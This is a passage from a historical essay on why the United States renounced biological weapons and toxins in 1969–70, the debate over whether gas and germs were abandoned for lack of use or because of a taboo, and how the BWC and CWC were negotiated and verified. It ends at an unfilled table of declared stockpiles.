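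Meselson called Kissinger that evening. According to the White House note of the call, Meselson was very pleased and said he had told reporters the decisions were sound. He asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together, and added, "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection."

Kissinger may have been polite, since few officials would tell a helpful professor that his paper had been useless. But he did not tell Meselson that the paper had changed anyone's mind. He valued it as a sign of outside support. During the call he told Meselson that his staff would resent it if liberals responded to every difficult step by criticising them for not going further, and in December he sent Nixon a memorandum collecting praise from Meselson, Doty and other scholars. Scientists' approval was one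 of the benefits Nixon could expect from the decision, even if their arguments had not caused it.

### Meselson and the toxins

Nixon had not mentioned toxins. The Army had developed two as weapons, and in October *The New York Times* had reported that the Army owned thousands of bullets filled with one of them, botulinum toxin. Toxins don't multiply or spread from person to person, so they could be classed as chemicals and kept. According to Meselson, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxin weapons however they were made, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Laird wanted to permit those that chemists synthesised in a laboratory.

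In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*. He began with the military case against toxins. Nerve agents acted faster than many toxins. They could also kill through the skin, so enemy troops had to wear cumbersome suits, whereas a gas mask was enough to stop a toxin. He conceded that scientists could probably develop toxins much more poisonous than nerve gas. An army would then need fewer tons of munitions, but the saving would be small compared with the thousands of tons of ordinary munitions that American forces fired every day in Vietnam.

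He then argued that no country seemed to have working toxin weapons, and that the United States would be worse off if poorer countries acquired them. An American toxin program would also require secrecy at Fort Detrick and keep the Arkansas plant in military use, so other governments would doubt that the biological program had ended. His last argument concerned Nixon's "authority and credibility", and he quoted a *Washington Post* editorial about the president: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism."

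Kissinger passed the paper to his staff. Guhin put a short summary of it, including the line about botulism, into his briefing for a meeting between Kissinger and Meselson planned for 11 February. On 14 February, the White House announced that the United States would renounce all toxin weapons, however they were made.

Statecraft credits this decision to Meselson alone. He says in the interview that Kissinger recommended the middle option, banning toxins made by living organisms but not those made by chemists. Nixon was at Key Biscayne in Florida, and Kissinger, unable to find Meselson's paper, phoned Doty to look for a copy. Kissinger called back late that evening to say that they had found it and that Nixon had chosen a complete ban. He later told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

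The surviving letters support part of this account, showing that Meselson sent the paper and that Kissinger's staff read it. The final decision also matched his recommendation. The rest comes from Meselson's memory, decades later, of what Kissinger had told him about an evening when Meselson was out to dinner. His memory is not always reliable. He recalls that the editorial contrasted botulism with nerve gas, but the original said typhoid. He also remembers Kissinger as already a good friend at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building. Yet the day after Nixon's announcement, he wrote to Kissinger that he wished the *Times* had been right to call them close friends, and that he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived. Kissinger wrote in 1970 that he had seen more of Meselson in Washington than at Harvard.

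Nixon also had other reasons to choose the complete ban. The State Department favoured it, and Wright mentions substantial comment in Congress about the omission of toxins. Still, if Meselson is right, Nixon went further than his national security adviser had recommended, and Meselson's paper is a plausible explanation. Meselson's argument about credibility depended on Nixon's November promise, because a president who had publicly rejected disease as a weapon would look foolish if he kept a poison that causes one. Kissinger remarked that nobody cared about toxins, which may be why so little persuasion was needed.

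### Rival explanations

Wright judged that the precise reasons for Nixon's decision "remain obscure". The documents released since then are consistent with at least four explanations.

Public pressure is the most obvious explanation, and Nixon's own comment about public relations supports it. It explains well why the government held a review in 1969 and not in 1966, but less well why Nixon gave up biological weapons. Most of the scandals were about chemical weapons, so a president who wanted only to satisfy public anger would have started with those. Nerve gas had killed the sheep and leaked on Okinawa, and the weapons the Army dumped at sea in those years were also chemical.

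Others emphasise diplomacy and the war in Vietnam. Most UN members regarded the American use of tear gas and herbicides as a breach of the Geneva Protocol, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would struggle without a settled policy. By giving up biological weapons and endorsing the British draft treaty, Nixon could look like a leader in disarmament without changing what his forces were doing in Vietnam. Wright suggests that the decision was partly a compromise, in which Nixon gave up the least militarily useful weapons to placate critics and kept the ones in use.

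A third explanation is that a country with nuclear weapons had little to lose by giving up biological ones. Meselson had concluded in 1963 that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weak countries at the expense of strong ones, and Wright calls this version of the argument possibly decisive. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, made the same case at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969. For a superpower, germs could be both unreliable and dangerously cheap, because it had better ways to destroy cities, while a poorer country might settle for a weapon whose effects were hard to predict.

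The fourth explanation is scientists' advice. One version credits both scientists and the public. It holds that scandals and Congress forced Nixon to look at the program, and that scientists then convinced him and his officials that ending it would be safe. On this view, the scientists' advice was necessary but not sufficient to end the program.

The failure of the 1966 petition suggests that scientists could not have ended the program alone. It is harder to show that they were necessary. If Meselson had not been involved, Swyter and Laird's analysts might have made the same case, and Laird would still have wanted to protect his chemical weapons by giving up the biological ones. Britain had dropped its program without a public campaign by scientists. But the American program had a working arsenal and the support of the Joint Chiefs, so it might well have lasted for years if nobody with technical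 authority had contradicted them. Laird's analysts were also largely following the science advisers' report.

Scientists probably affected the timing of the decision, and perhaps its scope. They helped inform the public, gave Laird grounds to overrule the Joint Chiefs and probably tipped the decision on toxins.

### Where the same critics failed

The government's treatment of chemical weapons is a useful check, because the same scientists were giving advice on them to the same officials.

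| Weapon | Scientists' advice | What the military wanted | Decision in 1969–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Give them up | Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them; Laird did not | Renounced |
| Toxins | Give them up | Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option | Renounced |
| Lethal gas | No first use; a limited deterrent might be reasonable | A larger program | Kept for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Stop using them in war | To continue using them in Vietnam | Exempted from the ban on first use |

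The comparison with lethal gas is imperfect. Many of the same people had publicly criticised both kinds of weapon, but in private they asked for less on gas than on biological weapons, so the government did not exactly reject their advice by keeping a chemical arsenal. The criticism may also have had some effect, since the United States made no new chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987, according to Wright. Still, the United States gave up only its biological weapons, despite the public campaign against both.

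Tear gas and herbicides are a better test. Meselson had the same access to Kissinger and used much the same arguments. He said that these weapons had little military value and that using them would encourage other countries to develop chemical weapons. He also warned that once armies abandoned the simple rule of "no gas", they would find it hard to agree on another. In 1970 he went to Vietnam to study the effects of herbicides. On 15 December he told Kissinger that he had found no enthusiasm for either weapon among the forces in the field, and that a general had predicted budget cuts would probably end the programs. According to Guhin's record of the meeting, Kissinger replied that tear gas obviously had some use in flushing enemy troops out of bunkers, and that the government could not deal with the issue formally until the war was over.

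Meselson succeeded with toxins, which the armed forces did not need, but failed with tear gas, which they were then using every day. In February, Guhin had put the amount at roughly 100 tons a month. Meselson's standing in the White House had not declined. In October, one of Kissinger's aides had described him as liberal and opposed to these weapons but "candid and helpful to us".

One would expect this if the scientists' influence depended mainly on military utility. An adviser who argues that a weapon is useless implicitly accepts that a useful one might be worth having. Advisers can win this argument quickly, because the government gives up little, but they have to make it again whenever the technology improves or a war creates a need. Meselson seems to have recognised the problem. In his paper on toxins, he admitted that better ones were feasible but argued that the United States should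 not develop them, because others would copy them. That argument applies to weapons that work, but it requires a government to believe that its own restraint will influence its rivals. With toxins, Nixon risked very little if that belief was wrong.

Moral objections also had some influence. Public revulsion at the idea of spreading disease made Nixon's announcement popular, and Meselson used it in his argument about credibility. But the American decisions do not show whether revulsion could have stopped a weapon that the president and his defense secretary both wanted. Laird and the science advisers favored giving up biological weapons, the politics favored it too, and only the Joint Chiefs objected. Because Nixon had so many reasons to give them up, even complete minutes could not establish which he would have acted on alone.

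We also can't tell from one case how often such advice succeeds. Meselson advises anyone who wants to stop a weapon to "go to the top", but admits that he might not have got there without knowing Kissinger, and that even very distinguished people rarely can. Having nuclear weapons did not make the American choice inevitable. The Soviet Union had them too, and its biologists knew as well as Meselson did how unpredictable germs were, yet it kept its biological program and continued it in secret after promising to stop.

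## Were gas and germs given up because they were useless or because they were taboo?

In 1969, most of the officials who reviewed the American biological arsenal concluded that the country had little use for it. Political scientists disagree about how such judgements arise. Some think that armies try a weapon and find it not very useful, and that governments then condemn something they never much wanted. Others think that armies neglect a weapon because people consider it shameful, and that after decades of neglect it really is of little use. In both cases officials would record the same reason, that the weapon had no military value, so the minutes of a single decision can't show which explanation is right.

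### Which way the cause runs

Cross and Carus write that the norms against biological weapons remain intact "mainly due to the disutility" of the weapons. They rely partly on Cross's 2024 article, *Is there a biological weapons taboo, and does it matter?* They name Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, as the scholar who best states the opposing case.

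In a 2024 chapter for NTI, Bentley describes the taboo against germ warfare as having three parts: disgust, stigma (people treat the weapon as abnormal and reject it) and "fetishization" (people treat the danger as exceptional and give it priority over others). Disease provokes this reaction because it is invisible, enters the body and can spread beyond its target. Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, adds that a victim can't run from an infection as they could from a gunman.

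Her main argument against the utility view is that analysts disagree about whether biological weapons are useful. She reasons that if their uselessness is in doubt, it cannot explain why nobody uses them, so the taboo must. This doesn't follow. Governments act on what their own advisers believe, even when other analysts disagree. And even if the weapons were useful, fear of retaliation could explain restraint as well as a taboo could.

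She also cites James Leonard, the American ambassador, who said that the United States negotiated the BWC to get a norm "on the books". His remark is good evidence that American diplomats valued the norm, but Nixon had already given up the weapons by then, and a government that has done so has a selfish reason to stigmatise anyone who keeps them. Bentley makes a similar argument about the Soviet Union, whose secret program came to light in the early 1990s without leading the United States to restart its own. The utility view predicts the same outcome, because a government that thought germ weapons useless in 1969 had no reason to want them back.

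Part of the dispute is about definitions. If a weapon's utility includes the diplomatic damage from being caught with it, the taboo counts as part of utility, and no evidence could refute the view that states gave up these weapons because they were useless. Counting only military utility keeps the two explanations separate.

### How gas became a special case

Chemical weapons are a better test case than biological ones because large armies have made them in bulk and used them in battle. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price asks why gas still carries a special stigma when people have resisted almost every new weapon since the crossbow. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that the taboo owes much to a series of accidents.

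In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed any. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the First World War, it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and military gas departments did the same to avoid closure. Opponents of gas warfare were making equally frightening predictions, so hardly anyone disputed the exaggerations, and the alarm led to demands for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians.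 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated earlier bans and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

If this history is right, scientists' moral objections had little to do with the taboo. Diplomats wrote the bans, industry lobbyists unintentionally helped create demand for them, and the experts at the Washington conference advised against treating gas as a special case.

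*Poison Weapons Taboo* objects that many societies, ancient and modern, have found poison repugnant, so the taboo probably comes from human biology as well as culture. That is plausible, and it would explain why the delegates singled out gas. But an ancient aversion can't explain why European armies used gas in 1915 and not in 1940.

Price and Tannenwald reject the idea that the taboo arose because gas was useless. Armed forces have often assessed gas favourably, and experts have never all agreed that it would bring no advantage. This refutes the claim that gas is useless, but not the weaker claim that other weapons usually work better. Price and Tannenwald also point out that gas is easier to defend against than any other recent offensive weapon, which limits its effect on a well-equipped army.

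### Why Europe's armies did not use gas

Before the Second World War, many people expected gas to be used routinely in it. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan was using it in China. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had large stocks. Yet apart from accidents and a few disputed incidents, the main European belligerents did not use gas against one another in battle. Germany did not hold back out of a general moral objection to gas, since it murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

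Scholars offer four main explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low utility | Planners reject gas even when the enemy cannot reply |
| Fear of retaliation | Armies use gas on enemies who cannot reply, or when they have nothing left to lose |
| Taboo | Leaders treat gas as a special political decision, armies prepare for it badly, and some forgo it where it would help |
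| Military culture | Armed forces neglect a weapon that does not fit their way of fighting, whatever the law or the enemy's arsenal |

The wartime record strongly supports fear of retaliation as a reason countries did not use gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, reports that Western planners had gas in mind throughout the war and would have used it if the enemy had used it first. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But Germany also had practical reasons. Many of its newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began, its early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials were running short.

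Fear of retaliation does not explain why states held back gas but not other weapons. Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders should have dreaded gas attacks more than firebombing or submarine attacks on civilian ships, which both sides carried out despite the risk of reprisals. That fear also does not easily explain why Hitler's government did not use gas in the spring of 1945, when it had little left to lose and held thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked. By then, however, it had few aircraft left to deliver gas.

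The best evidence against fear of retaliation and low utility as explanations for not using gas comes from the Pacific. Price and Tannenwald write that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the United States faced no threat of retaliation in kind. They overstate the second point, because Japan had gas and was using it in China, and an American gas attack in the Pacific might have started gas warfare in Europe while Germany was still fighting. But the battle of Okinawa continued for more than a month after Germany surrendered, and American forces did not use gas there either. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and this political commitment fits the taboo explanation better than the other two.

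Price and Tannenwald add several wars in which nobody had to fear gas in return, including those in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The last two are weak examples, because American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of using toxic weapons in Afghanistan, though that accusation is still disputed.

Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), compares gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. The armed forces regarded all three as militarily significant, and governments tried to limit them. States broke the limits on submarine warfare soon after the fighting began, and those on bombing after some initial restraint. Accidents and unintended attacks occurred in each case, but only some led to escalation. Legro concludes that the beliefs and customs of military organisations did more to determine which limits held than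 the balance of power or international norms did.

This explains why the three weapons had different histories, which fear of reprisals alone does not. Cross and Carus mention a case that fits, although it concerns germs. The SS pursued offensive biological weapons after Hitler had explicitly forbidden such work, so parts of the same state, under the same leader, wanted different weapons. But Legro's explanation raises the question of where a military culture comes from. Officers may have disliked gas because twenty years of law and public opinion had condemned it, which would credit the taboo, or because it had disappointed them in the First World War, which would credit its low utility.

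In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using poison gas would help Britain. German flying bombs were hitting London, and Allied troops were making slow progress in Normandy. He dismissed moral objections as absurd, since everyone had used gas in the previous war, and compared the shift in attitudes to changing fashions in women's skirts. The planners replied that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but dropped the idea, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

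Churchill evidently didn't share the taboo, but he expected other people's moral objections to cause him trouble. The military advised against gas because they doubted it would be useful and feared retaliation. Nobody can know whether the moral objections would have been enough to stop him if the military had been in favour.

According to Price and Tannenwald, almost all historians give three reasons why gas was not used in the Second World War: threats of retaliation, abhorrence reinforced by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and armed forces that were not ready. Some of those historians doubt that law or morality had much direct effect on wartime decisions. Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo had its effect earlier, by keeping armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. The generals of 1940 were therefore unprepared to use gas and could give that as a purely practical reason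 for not using it.

That is the strongest part of their argument, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Stigma is only one possible reason the armies were unprepared to use gas. Germany's shortage of raw materials is another, though a government that had planned to use gas might have set more aside. A firmer answer would require checking the armies' training and procurement records from the 1920s and 1930s for how often officers who asked for gas equipment were refused because of its legal or moral status.

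### Iraq breaks the rule

Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, is hard to reconcile with the taboo view. Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but its forces attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and Iraq kept using them until the war ended. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people, most of them civilians.

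Iraq used gas for years in its war with Iran, so its commanders presumably believed that it worked. How much gas contributed to Iraq's victories in 1988 is harder to judge, since Iraq also had more tanks and aircraft than Iran. Still, the war is hard to reconcile with the idea that armies give up gas because it is useless. It fits better with the idea that they give it up because they fear retaliation, since Iran had little or no gas to use in reply and Kurdish villagers had none.

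Price and Tannenwald accept that Iraq violated the taboo but argue that the way it did so shows the taboo's strength. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war. Even then it said it supported the general rule and claimed only a "right to defend itself". Earlier governments and politicians had defended gas more boldly. During the American debate over the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that a ban would force the United States to bayonet or blow up its next "savage" enemy when it could instead blind him for an hour and disarm him. No Iraqi official claimed gas was humane. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price says Iraq's denials even strengthened the idea that using gas is aberrant. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, makes the same argument about Syria.

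A theory that counts both obedience and violation as support for the taboo is difficult to refute. Iraq's denials are evidence that its leaders expected some harm from admitting to gas attacks. But the taboo did not stop Iraq from gassing Iranian soldiers, and a norm that affects only what a government says is much weaker than one that affects what its army does. There would be strong evidence against the theory if other armies had begun to use gas routinely after seeing Iraq go largely unpunished, but they did not. Price describes the Syrian gas attack of 2013 as the first on a large scale in 25 years.

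Price and Tannenwald also argue that the taboo has always protected some people less than others. The Hague declaration of 1899 applied only to wars between states that had accepted it, which regarded themselves as the civilised ones. Italy justified its use of gas by saying Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by telling his audience, "You are living on a civilized continent."

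This may be true, but the victims in Ethiopia, Iran and Kurdistan also had little or no gas of their own, so either contempt or impunity could explain why they were attacked. The Pacific war fits neither explanation well. American propaganda portrayed the Japanese as savages, and by 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, yet the United States did not attack with gas.

### What secrecy does to a weapon

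The utility view has a problem too, because nearly all biological programs have been secret. If governments considered the weapons merely useless, they would have little reason to be ashamed of them. Bentley says states go to extraordinary lengths to hide such arsenals because of the taboo, and Cross and Carus largely concede the point.

Secrecy also has operational uses. A poisoner wants the death to look natural, and an army does not want its enemy to prepare vaccines. These reasons no longer apply once a program closes, yet Cross and Carus report that most states never discuss the subject and that access even to information about former programs is restricted. They also say that Rhodesia's political leaders tried to distance themselves from a program in which they were complicit. Embarrassment and fear of legal trouble explain this behavior better than operational needs do.

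The norm may also have made the weapons less useful. Hidden weapons make poor deterrents, and Cross and Carus themselves say that governments hide these weapons partly because of the norm. The taboo therefore causes some of the low utility that they offer as an alternative explanation. Without the stigma and the treaty, a government could openly threaten its enemies with germs, as nuclear powers do with their weapons.

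Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, argues in her chapter of the NTI collection that secrecy also reduces the utility of biological weapons by slowing learning. The weapons depend on laboratory skills that people acquire through years of practice and direct contact with other experts, but a covert program divides its staff into compartments and limits what they can tell one another. The Soviet program cost billions of dollars, yet its scientists spent its last 20 years largely on engineering new pathogens, without success, and never built a ballistic missile warhead that could protect the agents on re-entry.

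If she is right, a government may hide its program for fear of exposure, get worse weapons as a result, and eventually close the program because the weapons are poor. Officials would then record only the poor quality of the weapons as the reason for closing it.

The American program, which was less secret, suggests that this effect has limits. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the program cost $700 million over 27 years and produced only a small arsenal of bombs, with no missile to deliver them. Some historians judge it less harshly, but if she is even partly right, living agents are hard to turn into weapons with or without a stigma. The taboo probably made biological weapons less useful, but nobody can say by how much.

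### A slow route to influence

Historians can often establish which reasons officials weighed. The British planners of 1944, for example, worried about retaliation and about whether gas would work. Historians find it much harder to establish why those planners had so few trained troops, so little equipment or such a low opinion of gas. Stigma, tight budgets and disappointing trials could each have caused this neglect over the preceding decades, and each could have reinforced the others.

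If norms can reduce a weapon's utility over time, scientists may influence governments without persuading a minister. For example, their campaigning might make a field of weapons research disreputable, so that fewer good graduates apply to work in it and ambitious officers avoid it. Twenty years later, a defence minister might review the mediocre program, see little value in it and close it, and the file would not mention the scientists. Judged by President Johnson's response, the 1966 petition achieved nothing, but that does not show how it affected the standing of biological weapons work among young biologists or army officers.

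So far, this is more a possibility than a finding. In Price and Tannenwald's history of the gas taboo, diplomats and industry lobbyists matter more than scientists. The process is also slow and unreliable. Italy began using gas in Ethiopia ten years after the Geneva Protocol was signed, and almost sixty years after the signing, UN investigators confirmed that gas had been used against Iran.

Public warnings can also make a weapon seem more useful. In a 1999 memo that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote of biological weapons that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. Exaggerated fears of gas had helped to produce a ban in the 1920s, so scientists who publicise how terrible a weapon would be cannot be sure whether they will help to get it banned or attract a terrorist group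 to it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to emphasise how difficult biological weapons are to make. Bentley wants them to present germ warfare as wrong in itself rather than as a strategic miscalculation. The argument from difficulty would probably persuade a defence ministry more easily, but it will lose its force if technology makes the weapons easier to produce. The moral argument would still apply to a weapon that worked, but Iraq ignored it when it had an effective weapon and an enemy who could not retaliate.

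## What did the treaties add?

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas and germs, and Iraq broke it for years in its war with Iran. The BWC and the CWC also banned possessing these weapons. Yet the Soviet Union expanded its biological program after signing the BWC, and Syria gassed its own people after joining the CWC. Neither treaty could disarm a government determined to keep its weapons. The two treaties had more effect on governments that had already decided to disarm, because they made that decision harder to reverse. The CWC also supplied inspectors to watch the weapons being destroyed.

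### A ban without inspectors

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, Britain wanted a separate treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union still insisted on one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet delegation in Geneva unexpectedly gave way and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons. American and Soviet diplomats agreed on a common text by August, the UN General Assembly endorsed a revised version in December, and the BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

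The final text of the BWC was weaker than Britain's original draft. Britain had proposed that the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Under the BWC, a suspicious government has to go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Each party had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its stocks or put them to peaceful use, but did not have to prove that it had done so.

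The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments doubted that inspectors would achieve much. Fermenters that make medicines or dairy products can also make anthrax. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) adds that weapons plants have few outward features visible to satellites, and that many governments still believe nobody can monitor compliance with the BWC.

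American officials also had reason to think that a cheat would gain little, because germs seemed to add little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1969, the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable. Smithson calls this assessment far off the mark, but also reports that Soviet commanders lost interest in the late 1960s, once their nuclear forces were well established. The CIA may have been roughly right in 1969 and wrong two years later. A treaty that relies on weapons having little use, rather than on inspectors, has no protection if a state comes to see them as useful.

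### The Soviet program grows

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Around 1970 a well-connected biochemist persuaded its leaders that new biotechnology could produce better ones, and they rebuilt the program while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. Smithson is the source for the secret decisions in the table.

| Year | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Submits a draft ban on biological weapons | Orders a modern biological weapons program |
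| 1972–73 | Signs the BWC | Sets up a scientific council to supervise the program, then Biopreparat, a civilian organisation, to carry it out |
| 1975 | Ratifies the BWC, which takes effect | Approves a plan to make more effective weapons by genetic engineering |
| 1979–80 | Blames contaminated meat for an anthrax outbreak | Cleans up after a leak from a military plant |
| 1986–87 | Agrees to exchange information with other parties | Approves a five-year plan costing about a billion dollars |

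Smithson estimates that the Soviet program had 40 to 50 sites and employed about 65,000 people. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the defence ministry and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. Iraq's program employed about 500. Smithson visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists, but the staff figures draw heavily on the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat.

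Many Biopreparat plants also made medicines and veterinary products, which gave them a cover story. The organisers hid the purpose of the work from much of their own staff, telling scientists with low clearance that they were defending the country against an aggressive American program. Only those with higher clearance learned that the work was offensive. The treaty may have been one reason for this disguise, though the Soviet Union was also secretive about military work that no treaty forbade.

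Historians disagree about how usable the weapons were. Smithson describes plans to load smallpox and plague onto long-range missiles and to spray other agents from bombers. Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet Union had a military doctrine for using germs on the battlefield, citing the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. American agencies thought Alibek exaggerated how much agent the plants could make, but visitors to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, later found a plant that could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. The production capacity is therefore well established, but the missile plans depend much more on Alibek's word.

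In April 1979, workers at a military compound in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and anthrax escaped. Dozens of people downwind died. Officials told local doctors that contaminated meat was the cause, ordered vaccinations, and had large parts of the compound bulldozed or paved over. By March 1980, American military intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a physician who had spoken to the victims' doctors. The symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food.

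The United States raised the outbreak with the Soviet government that month, while the BWC's parties were holding their first review conference. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, he led a team to Sverdlovsk, and its 1994 paper showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the compound. No party used the BWC's complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories and the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

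Defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons program, which could not be detected through the treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgement of the Soviet program the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The American and British governments protested privately to Moscow in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied doing any offensive work.

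Alibek joined a return visit to the United States in December 1991. He later said he had found no trace of the American program that was supposed to justify his own. He moved to the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet program in detail. That year, President Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed and banned further work by decree.

By then the program had largely run out of money. Smithson writes that the economic collapse of 1991 essentially halted the work before the plants had produced the newest agents. The BWC gave the American and British governments legal grounds to protest and gave Yeltsin an obligation to honour. The treaty had not slowed the program's growth, and may have made the program more attractive, since a secret arsenal is worth more when rivals have given theirs up. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage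 over the United States at a fraction of the cost of other arms.

### Would inspections have helped?

Smithson argues that Iraq shows biological weapons inspections can work. Iraq had bought about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, from a British company in the name of its health ministry. That was far more than its hospitals could use, and UN inspectors pressed Iraq about it until the government admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors succeeded even though Iraq's scientists had signed a document accepting execution if they talked.

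But those inspectors had powers that no government would accept voluntarily. They worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with Security Council backing, and still needed four years. A team with ordinary treaty powers would have had a harder time in the Soviet Union, which had far more sites and a nuclear arsenal. Inspections might still have made cheating harder by forcing Biopreparat to keep thousands of people and dozens of plants ready for a visit.

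From 1995 to 2001, the BWC's parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and trade secrets at risk. The parties still exchange information once a year, but nobody verifies it and many governments send nothing.

### Washington and Moscow decide first

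The BWC committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another twenty years. As with biological weapons, the governments with the largest arsenals made important decisions before they had a treaty.

In 1984, George Bush, then vice president, presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Many assumed the Soviet Union would refuse. In 1985, Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stockpile, partly to make way for new "binary" weapons, whose two less dangerous ingredients mix in flight. In 1987, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country had stopped making chemical weapons, and his government accepted compulsory inspections. That December, the United States began making binary weapons.

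On 1 June 1990, Bush, now president, and Gorbachev agreed to end production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That would have left both countries heavily armed, and the United States still wanted to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. On 13 May 1991, Bush gave up the reserve and promised that once the treaty took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

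Less than three months before Bush's announcement, American forces had defeated a chemically armed Iraq without needing chemical weapons of their own. The weapons' low utility is therefore a good explanation for the timing, but it does not explain why Bush made his promise conditional on the treaty. The United States could have scrapped its weapons without one, but it wanted other countries to give up theirs in return, and only an agreement could provide that. The 1990 deal with Gorbachev never took effect because the CWC superseded it.

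### How the chemical treaty checks its members

A state that joins the CWC declares its chemical weapons and any plant that has made them since 1946. Inspectors check the declaration, seal or monitor the weapons, and watch their destruction. The state also declares industrial sites that handle chemicals on the treaty's three lists. The listed chemicals range from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors visit a selection of these sites every year to check that each is making what its owner declared.

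These routine visits would miss a secret factory, so the CWC also allows challenge inspections. Any party can demand that inspectors go to any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state can cover equipment and negotiate over access to particular rooms, but it cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

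No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, may be challenged in return, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The possibility of a challenge could still deter a state from building a secret plant, but after almost thirty years without one, a state that wants to cheat has less reason to fear it.

Chemical companies helped make routine inspection possible. Industry representatives met government negotiators in Canberra in 1989, and firms opened plants for trial inspections and helped write the rules protecting trade secrets. The companies had commercial motives. Western suppliers had attracted bad publicity for selling chemicals and equipment to Iraq and Libya, and the CWC restricted trade in listed chemicals with states that did not join. In 1997, the American industry's main association lobbied the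 Senate to approve the treaty. American drug companies, by contrast, resisted routine visits under the BWC's proposed protocol.

### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared chemical weapons. South Korea has never publicly confirmed that it was one of them, and the OPCW refers to it only as "a State Party".

| State | Declared chemicals, in tonnes | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|
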